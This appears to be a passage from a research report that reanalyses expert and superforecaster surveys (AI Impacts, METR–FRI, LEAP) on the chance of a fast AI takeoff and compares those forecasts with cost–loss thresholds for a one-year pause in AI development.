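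For the argument question, the choice between mean and median makes little difference, because the answers spread fairly evenly and the median is also about 43%. The choice matters much more when a few people give high answers and most give low ones, as in the survey's extinction questions. Asked about extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years, 655 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. These are p(doom) figures, so the threshold for comparison is c / (V × e), without q. A one-year pause would probably avert much less than a fifth of the risk over a century. If it averted 2% of that risk, the four thresholds would be 0.5%, 2.5%, 5% and 25%, the same as the reference thresholds for takeoff. The mean is well above the third threshold, and the median equals it.

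The mean has a weakness too, because it depends heavily on the highest answers. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that extinction estimates in a December 2024 survey, evidently the AI Impacts one, were 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th. Since the mean is about 18%, the highest quarter of answers must account for at least half of it. Some of those answers may be careless. A decision-maker who distrusts them should give them less weight in the mean rather than switch to the median, which would ignore how high they are even if some of them are right.

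### From a conditional answer to a probability of takeoff soon

Of the 675 researchers asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. One might expect most to choose slower if 44% were the chance of a takeoff during a one-year pause. Some may think a takeoff would probably go well. Others may accept the argument but expect its conditions to hold only in the distant future.

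A researcher could be 90% sure that automated research would speed up progress tenfold and also think that such automation is fifty years away. The formula for the pause threshold needs the probability that a takeoff starts soon enough for the pause to affect it:

p = P(HLMI arrives in the period) × P(fast takeoff, given that HLMI arrives then)

Grace and colleagues combined the answers of 1,714 respondents to the 2023 survey and got a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This is close to assuming that nobody pauses, since a forced halt to AI development would probably count as a disruption.

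The table shows the explosion answers multiplied by several probabilities of arrival. The number in brackets is how many of the four reference thresholds each result exceeds.

| Chance that HLMI arrives | Argument is correct (mean 44%) | Speed-up within two years (median 20%) | Superintelligence within two years (median 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, arrival assumed | 44% (4) | 20% (3) | 10% (3) |
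| 50%, the forecast for 2047 | 22% (3) | 10% (3) | 5% (2) |
| 10%, the forecast for 2027 | 4.4% (2) | 2% (1) | 1% (1) |
| 2%, an average year from 2027 to 2047 | 0.9% (1) | 0.4% (0) | 0.2% (0) |

The 50% row is too favourable to a pause, because a pause in 2026 would probably avert much less than a fifth of the expected loss from a takeoff in 2045. The 2% row is probably too unfavourable, because safety research done during a pause would still be useful for a takeoff that began two or three years later. For a pause starting now, the relevant period is likely a few years, so the 10% row is the most useful of the four.

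Even the 10% row seems too low, because two of its figures come from medians and the means are probably higher. One of the extinction questions also had a median of 10%, but its mean was 19.4%. If the superintelligence answers were equally skewed, the last column would nearly double, but the number of thresholds exceeded would change only in the 50% row.

Multiplying two averages can also give too low a result if the same people gave high answers to both questions. Suppose half the respondents gave a 20% chance that HLMI arrives soon and an 80% chance that a takeoff follows, while the other half gave zero for both. The average person's probability of a takeoff soon would be 8%, but the product of the two averages is 10% × 40%, or 4%. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so for respondents who received both questions, researchers could multiply each person's answers before averaging.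 Tom Adamczewski's open-source code, which accompanies the report described in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, would make this easier.

HLMI is also a demanding condition. It requires machines to beat people at every task, including surgery and wiring a house, but an intelligence explosion might need only the automation of AI research, which would probably come earlier. Automating AI research is closer to the condition in the argument question, in which AI does nearly all research and development, so 10% is probably too low a multiplier for that column.

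The forecast is also three years old, and researchers now expect HLMI sooner. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll's definition of AGI was looser than that of HLMI, requiring only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

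The Cybernews poll also covered timing directly, which the AI Impacts explosion questions do not. Of respondents, 26.2% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps build a better version of itself with little human input, already existed. Another 21.4% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and these figures are not probabilities of a fast takeoff, because the definition sets no minimum speed and a share of respondents is not an average credence. But if nearly half of researchers think the feedback loop has begun or will begin by 2028, a 10% chance that its preconditions will soon be met looks out of date.

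### How the wording changed the answers

The forecast for HLMI depends strongly on how the organisers asked the question. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half fixed periods and asked for the probability of HLMI by the end of each. The forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years with the first method and 34 years with the second. Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint that they weighted the two methods equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

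Changing the definition made an even larger difference. Some respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast put a 10% chance on this by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is nearly 70 years later than the one for HLMI, although one would expect the two to happen at about the same time because occupations consist of tasks. With the occupation forecast, the table's 10% row would be for 2037 instead of 2027, and nearly all of the period until then would come after a one-year pause.

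Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, and that respondents forecast four specific occupations before forecasting all of them. Thinking through the examples may have made full automation seem further off. In the preprint they add that some respondents may have thought the occupation question was about adoption, although it asked only about feasibility. The gap persisted in 2024, when the forecast dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

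The organisers did not test different wordings of the argument question. Its lowest answer band runs from 0% to 20%, which includes three of the four reference thresholds. A researcher who thought the argument had a 0.1% chance of being right would choose the same band as one who said 19%, so the survey cannot show how many researchers would put the chance below 0.5% or 5%. The width of this band has little effect on the mean, which would fall only from about 44% to 42% if everyone in the band had meant zero. The bands might also have pulled answers towards the middle, as people who are unsure may choose the central option.

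Grace and colleagues accept that such large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the answers, and that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events. But they say that technical training may make researchers less susceptible to such effects, and that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities of very bad outcomes. They also argue that researchers' knowledge of the technology makes their guesses worth combining with other evidence, such as trends and economic models.

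### Non-response

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part, and the result would be misleading if their views differed from those of the respondents. Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but usually about 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited. The organisers paid respondents $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised participation. They also described the subject only vaguely in the invitations, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be more likely to reply. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people already preoccupied with the subject.

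The organisers found that most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Among the highly cited researchers who did respond, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. People who did not respond could still hold different views for reasons unrelated to citations or career length. In the 2024 survey, staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

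Even if every researcher who did not reply would have put the chance that the argument is correct at zero, the mean for everyone invited would be 15% of 44%, or 6.6%, which is above three of the four thresholds. Multiplying by the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 leaves about 0.7%, just above the lowest threshold. Non-response could therefore lower the estimate by at most a factor of about seven, less than the factor of ten from allowing for HLMI's arrival date.

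## The METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot on AI research acceleration

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to ask 18 people how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The median answer was 20% among eight AI experts and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The study was much smaller than the AI Impacts surveys, but those did not ask whether a takeoff would happen by a particular date.

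Both medians are above three of the four reference thresholds for a pause. But the two groups disagreed far more about the harm an acceleration would do than about its probability. The threshold calculated from each group's own estimates is about 0.3% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters, so under the same rule a pause is warranted on the experts' estimates but not on the superforecasters'.

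### What counts as a threefold acceleration

METR measures AI progress by growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The growth from an early model to a later, better one is how many times more computing power the early model's developers would have needed to match the later one, using only the algorithms of their own time and about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much as the early model's for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

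The forecasters gave the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, or by roughly 3 million to 11 million over six years. Matching that in two years would take growth of about 1,700 to 3,400 times a year.

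A threefold acceleration is at the mild end of an intelligence explosion, and AI might not be the cause, because companies could also speed up progress by buying far more chips. Both groups thought this unlikely. They expected the fastest gains in post-training enhancements, the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run.

The event only loosely matches a fast takeoff. The experts generally assumed that an acceleration this large meant AGI, but the superforecasters were split, so their 8% covers some futures without AGI that the experts would not have counted. The question did not tell forecasters to assume that nobody pauses, so a few may have allowed for a slowdown.

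### The two groups' forecasts

| Event | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. METR also asked how likely these events would be if AI progress became three or ten times faster. Experts and superforecasters both gave clearly higher probabilities, and the proportional increases were similar, but the superforecasters started so low that their probabilities barely rose in absolute terms. Experts expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters doubted that it would do this or cause Covid-level disasters, because of technical and physical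 barriers and because people would intervene.

METR calls these results suggestive and warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one person changing their answer can shift it a lot. The experts were also not typical AI researchers. METR invited people with experience in technical research or AI forecasting. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research.

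The cost–loss rule uses mean probabilities, and in a group this divided the mean could be far from the median. If nine superforecasters put the probability of a disaster at 0.1% and the tenth put it at 10%, the median would be 0.1% and the mean about 1.1%. A threshold based on the median would then be about eleven times too high.

### Each group's own threshold

The medians for extreme events, 18% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters, can stand in for q, the probability that a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe. With a fixed cost (c) of 0.01 years of output, an effectiveness (e) of 20% and V = 100, the experts' threshold is 0.01/(0.18 × 100 × 0.2), or about 0.3%. The superforecasters' threshold is 0.01/(0.005 × 100 × 0.2), or 10%.

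| Size of the catastrophe (V), in years of output | Experts' threshold (credence 20%) | Superforecasters' threshold (credence 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 1,000% |

The experts' credence is above their threshold in the first two rows, and the superforecasters' credence is below theirs in all three. Neither group's credence reaches its threshold when V is 1.

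A V of 100 is too high for the events that the forecasters considered, because it is roughly the loss from human extinction. Valuing lives the same way, a V of 1 is equivalent to the death of one person in a hundred, which is worse than Covid-19. A doubling of energy consumption might not be a loss, since a takeoff that went well could cause it.

The medians are also poor substitutes for q, because they are not conditional on an acceleration. Rewriting the rule as p × q > c/(V × e) limits this error, because p × q is the probability that an acceleration and a catastrophe both happen, which can't exceed the probability of a catastrophe from all causes. At V = 100 the right-hand side is 0.05%. If the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe is 0.5%, they should favour a pause as long as at least a tenth of that risk comes from an acceleration. With p at 8%, this requires a q of only about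 0.6%. They gave higher figures when told to assume an acceleration, so their estimates are too close to the threshold to show whether they should favour a pause at V = 100.

At V = 1 the right-hand side is 5%. The superforecasters' estimates can't reach it, because they put the probability of catastrophe from all causes below 0.5%. The experts' estimates would reach it if their q were above 25%, which is possible given that their median without an acceleration was already above 18%.

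The experts' p is 2.5 times the superforecasters' (20% against 8%), but their q is at least 36 times as high. With the experts' p and their own q, the superforecasters would pass the threshold only at V = 100. With their own p and the experts' q, they would pass it at both V = 100 and V = 10. Lowering V from 100 to 1 raises either group's threshold a hundredfold, and neither group gave a figure for V. The disagreement about a pause therefore comes mostly from q and V, and only a little from the chance of an acceleration.

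### What the evidence would be worth to each group

The forecasts that assume success at month-long projects show how much that success would change each group's forecasts. Bayes' rule measures the change in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

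The superforecasters' odds rise from 0.087 (0.08/0.92) to 0.22 (0.18/0.82), a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' odds rise from 0.25 to 0.258, a ratio of 1.03. The evidence would nearly close the gap between the two groups' forecasts of acceleration, but almost all of the movement would come from the superforecasters.

The experts may have barely changed their forecast because they thought the result had little bearing on acceleration, or because they already expected AI to do this well. If they would have put acceleration at 10% without the result, their overall forecast of 20% implies that they thought the result about 95% likely. Both groups gave the second reason for ignoring RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day. Many of them already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. A different condition did raise the experts' forecast. They thought a threefold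 acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Waiting for better evidence about AI makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision. The experts would favour a pause at V = 100 with or without the month-long result. Superforecasters with a threshold of 10% would reverse their decision if their probability rose from 8% to 18%. At V = 10 their threshold is 100%, so evidence about acceleration alone could not persuade them to pause, and they would need evidence about harm.

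Weaker evidence can also raise a forecast by making the month-long result more likely. Suppose a superforecaster would give acceleration an 18% chance if AI achieved the result and a 4% chance if it did not. An overall forecast of 8% then implies a 29% chance of the result. News that raised this chance to 43% would bring the forecast to 10%.

### How close AI has come to month-long research

By late 2026 the published results had moved towards METR's condition without meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues report, from the system cards that developers publish with new models, that AI generally does better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them. Forty hours is about a quarter of a working month, and optimisation problems have a score to improve, while METR's condition concerned open-ended projects. The same models had low pass rates on complex debugging.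 A study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in choosing what to try and in carrying it out.

Other evidence comes from inside AI companies. Anthropic compared its Claude models with its own researchers on deciding what to do next in a research project. Its Mythos Preview model beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, although Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI for research is probably still small next to spending on salaries and experiments.

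*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes some observers who take the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A person in the second group would assign a likelihood ratio close to 1 to every result above.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

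Faster research does not necessarily lead to ever-faster research. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities to find out whether this would happen:

- how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
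- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the process dies away.

The paper sets the first elasticity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Models trained with 2.7 times the computing power score about 6.5 points higher, and the paper assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is a rate of return rather than a threshold for pausing.

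Their rough estimate of the actual return is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. If better algorithms raise effective compute by 10%, models score about 0.6 points higher, research effort rises by 5% to 6%, and algorithms eventually improve by the same amount. The next round adds only about 3%.

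The authors think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since staff reported it themselves. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code merged per person, and Thomas Kwa argues from this in METR's *Research Notes* that the true gain is plausibly above twofold. A twofold gain works out at a return of about 4% a point, and even an eightfold gain would give a return slightly below the 15% threshold.

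The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because the cited estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would be about 18% with 2.5-fold progress and about 7%, below the 9% estimate, with tenfold progress. The return from more capable AI is also probably rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. The calibration is therefore modest evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in 2026, and weak evidence about 2028.

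A self-sustaining loop could still stall. If two steps in training each use half the computing power and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, efficiency only about doubles, and further progress depends on the other step. Experiments may also need more computing power than companies can buy. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

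AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. That improvement alone might not count in METR's question, because METR relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge each model's economic value, as no benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability. But AI progress could become three times faster for two years without being self-sustaining, so a return below 15% does not rule out METR's event.

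Cunningham and colleagues include the METR–FRI forecasts in their evidence for acceleration. Using their paper to update those forecasts without excluding them from its evidence would count the same opinions twice.

### Signs of acceleration in public records

An acceleration in AI research should eventually show up in the rate of discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster discovery in three fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. Mathematics probably sped up too, although METR found this hard to measure. In algorithms, the field closest to the pilot's question, METR tracked seven long-running series and found no clear acceleration in any of them.

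One of these series is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The time required fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling, since AI has set new records on individual optimisation problems at little cost. Perhaps people have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or AI is better suited to it. Companies may also be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret, which METR considers quite plausible. If so, public records would look much the same with or without an acceleration, so the lack of one in those records should lower a forecaster's odds of acceleration only slightly.

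Measures of AI capabilities show more sign of acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures show strong evidence of faster progress, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This fits the forecasters' view that post-training would speed up the most. The faster progress is only weak evidence of a feedback loop, because human researchers could have produced the same jump by finding a better training method.

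METR has begun to measure how much research productivity rises with each gain in capability, which is the number most needed. In a pilot published in November 2026, it randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training code. Dividing the difference in productivity by the difference between the two models' scores on Epoch's index would give a return that could be compared directly with the 15% threshold.

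## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The METR pilot had only 18 participants. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up in June 2025, and in mid-2026 asked the panel about both the harms and the benefits of AI under the same scenarios of rapid and slow progress.

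If a pause has no downside in worlds without rapid progress, the probability of rapid progress doesn't affect whether the pause is worthwhile. If the only benefit of rapid progress is the lives it would save from three diseases, a one-year pause is worthwhile when it averts more than about 1.8% of the extra risk of catastrophe. If rapid progress would also give everyone ten more years of life, the pause must avert more than about 39% of that risk.

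### Members and scenarios

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute plans to send out a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month for three years, and had completed ten waves by July 2026.

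The four expert groups gave similar forecasts in the first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The disagreement was among individuals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) attributes about half of the total variation to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that most of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

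Several waves of the panel use three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone has put it to use. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses and summarises the same scenarios.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs | Robots |
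|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews as good as a capable doctoral student's | Half of those that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all of those that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Years of work take months or even days | Better than every freelancer | Help in any home or factory |

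### The dispute over the first wave

In the first wave, forecasters predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

When the institute published its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One compared it to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win, and nobody can work out the 90% from the 55%.

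The size of the problem depends on how panelists would vote in each kind of world. Let h be the share who would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and l the share who would choose it anyway. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability p expects a share of

s = p × h + (1 − p) × l

so p = (s − l)/(h − l). The same 23% is then consistent with very different beliefs.

| Would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid (h) | Would choose it anyway (l) | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
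|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The 23% equals the probability only if the panel is certain to vote unanimously and correctly. This is unlikely, because people disagree even about what AI can do now. Some told the institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario, while one critic put the chance of reaching it by 2030 below 0.1%. At least one superforecaster also admitted misreading the question as one about probability, so the average probably mixes two kinds of answer.

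The institute accepted the criticism and, in November 2025, corrected the post and the full report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its staff defended the question because a prediction about a future vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. This is a good reason to include such a question, but the answer still doesn't give the experts' probability that the rapid scenario will happen.

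### Whether the rapid scenario can stand in for a takeoff

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked a better question between October 2025 and February 2026. Their respondents, who were not the LEAP panel, gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The middle half of the economists' answers ranged from 7% to 20%. The averages are mean probabilities, which the cost–loss rule requires.

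These forecasts are still not probabilities of a fast takeoff, because the scenario describes a level that AI reaches by a date. Steady progress that reached that level by 2030 would count, but a takeoff that began in 2031 would not. Forecasters also had to pick the closest of three descriptions, so a world that fell somewhat short of the rapid scenario could still be classed as rapid if it was closer to that than to the moderate one.

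A later LEAP answer suggests that this looseness matters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in Wave 8 (April to May 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 if it happened before 2100. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, whereas the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home. A 14% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of the easier target by 2039, although the two surveys had different respondents and the 14% is a mean while the 20% comes from medians.

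The 14% is best read as an upper limit on the probability of a fast takeoff by 2030. If one happened, almost any panel would choose the rapid scenario, so the takeoff can hardly be more likely than that choice. The limit is above three of the four reference thresholds (0.5%, 2.5% and 5%), but this doesn't show that the probability of a takeoff exceeds any of them, because it could be far below the limit. The limit does suggest that the probability is below the highest threshold, 25%. On these forecasts, a pause that cost 5% of a year's output to prevent a catastrophe worth ten years of output would not be justified.

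Both surveys may be out of date. Experts who answered Waves 1 and 8 raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the wave closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

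### Forecasts of catastrophe

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The first two columns below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The last column comes from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), for which forecasters did not have to assume any scenario.

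| Catastrophe by | Rapid progress | Slow progress | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 2100 | 10% | 2% | 5% |

All of these are medians for the experts, and the means are probably higher.

The last column gives a rough check on how probable the experts thought rapid progress was. If they had considered only the two scenarios, a 2% risk by 2050 would imply a 25% weight on rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030 and 38% for 2100. The true weight should be lower, because some of the extra risk would come from moderate progress. Medians don't necessarily combine the way one person's probabilities do, but the check is more consistent with the economists' 14% than with any figure above a third.

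The 10% risk by 2100 equals the reference value of q, the conditional probability of catastrophe. But the death of one person in ten costs about 10 years of world output, compared with about 100 for extinction, so the LEAP forecasts support the reference thresholds of 5% and 25% more directly than those of 0.5% and 2.5%. The forecasts don't specify how many people beyond the first tenth would die.

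In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective rules. The median expert thought it 62% likely that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so many of them expect warnings. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The catastrophe forecasts therefore already allow for some government action, and the risk without it would be higher.

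AI models gave higher estimates than the experts. The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median forecast of four leading models, which in September 2026 was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The forecast for 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the condition that AI capabilities would grow faster over the next six months than each model had forecast. This conditional result deserves less trust than the others, because Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

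### Forecasts of benefits

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, appears to be the latest wave with published results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria combined, and for American life expectancy.

| | 2023 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
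|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from the three diseases, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because the deaths are mainly due to poverty and poor health services. Several thought AI might reduce deaths by reducing poverty.

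If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Developing economies were expected to grow about 6%, not much above the 4.4% of 2025. Forecasters expected almost no change in life satisfaction. The world average is 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the pace of AI.

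### A comparison without the probability of takeoff

The two waves together allow a comparison of lives lost and saved. Rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe by 2100 by 8 percentage points, from 2% to 10%. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of the world's 8 billion people, so the expected extra deaths are at least 0.08 × 800 million, or 64 million.

By 2050, rapid progress would avert 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases. If a pause delayed every stage of that improvement by a year, the additional deaths would total one year's worth at the final rate, about 1.15 million.

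Let p be the probability of rapid progress and e the share of the extra risk that a one-year pause would avert. The pause saves more lives than it costs when

p × e × 64 million > p × 1.15 million

Both sides contain p, because a pause averts these deaths and delays these cures only if rapid progress was coming. p cancels, leaving e > 1.15/64, or about 1.8%. Someone should therefore reach the same decision whether they give rapid progress a 1% or a 60% chance. This is the forgone-benefit formula with the fixed cost c set to zero.

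With the reference e of 20%, the pause would avert 12.8 million expected deaths, about eleven times as many as it would cause. But removing a fifth of the risk over three-quarters of a century is very different from removing a fifth of the risk in the next few years, and half of the 8 points fall after 2050. If the lessons of a one-year pause reduced only the earlier risk, the pause would have to remove a much larger share of it to avert as many deaths.

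| Risk counted up to | Extra risk from rapid progress | Expected extra deaths | Share a pause must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.92 points | 7.4 million | 16% |
| 2050 | 4 points | 32 million | 3.6% |
| 2100 | 8 points | 64 million | 1.8% |

A pause that averted 2% of the risk over the whole period would prevent only about 130,000 more deaths than it caused. The dispute over a pause would then be about e, for which there is hardly any evidence, instead of p, for which there are many forecasts.

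### What the comparison leaves out

If the pause has a fixed cost, the probability of rapid progress matters again, because the world bears that cost even if no rapid progress was coming. If the death of everyone counts as a loss of 100 years of world output, 64 million deaths equal 0.8 years and 1.15 million deaths equal about 0.014 years. With e at 20% and a fixed cost of c years of output, the threshold is c/(0.8 × 0.2 − 0.014), which is 6.9% when c is 0.01 and 34% when c is 0.05. The economists' 14% for the rapid scenario is between the two.

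Leaving out longer lives matters much more than leaving out the fixed cost. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher with rapid progress than with slow. If the whole world gained as much, a one-year delay would lose roughly ten years of life for each person born in a year. A stable population of 8 billion living about 80 years has 100 million births a year, so the delay would lose about 1 billion years of life. On Bostrom's assumption that people alive today have 40 years left on average, the 64 million deaths in the catastrophe would lose 2.56 billion years. The pause would then have to avert 39% of the extra risk, nearly twice the reference e.

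The ten-year gain is a forecast for one rich country, and the gain elsewhere could be smaller. A worldwide gain of five years would halve the required share to about 20%. A death toll must reach at least 10% to count as a catastrophe.

| Average death toll of a catastrophe | Share to avert, counting the three diseases | Share to avert, counting ten more years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | 1.8% | 39% |
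| 30% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 4% |

Giving any weight to future generations would lower the figures in the last row further. People who expect most AI catastrophes to end in extinction can therefore accept the longer-lives argument and still favour a pause, while those who expect a death toll near 10% can do so only if the pause would be very effective.

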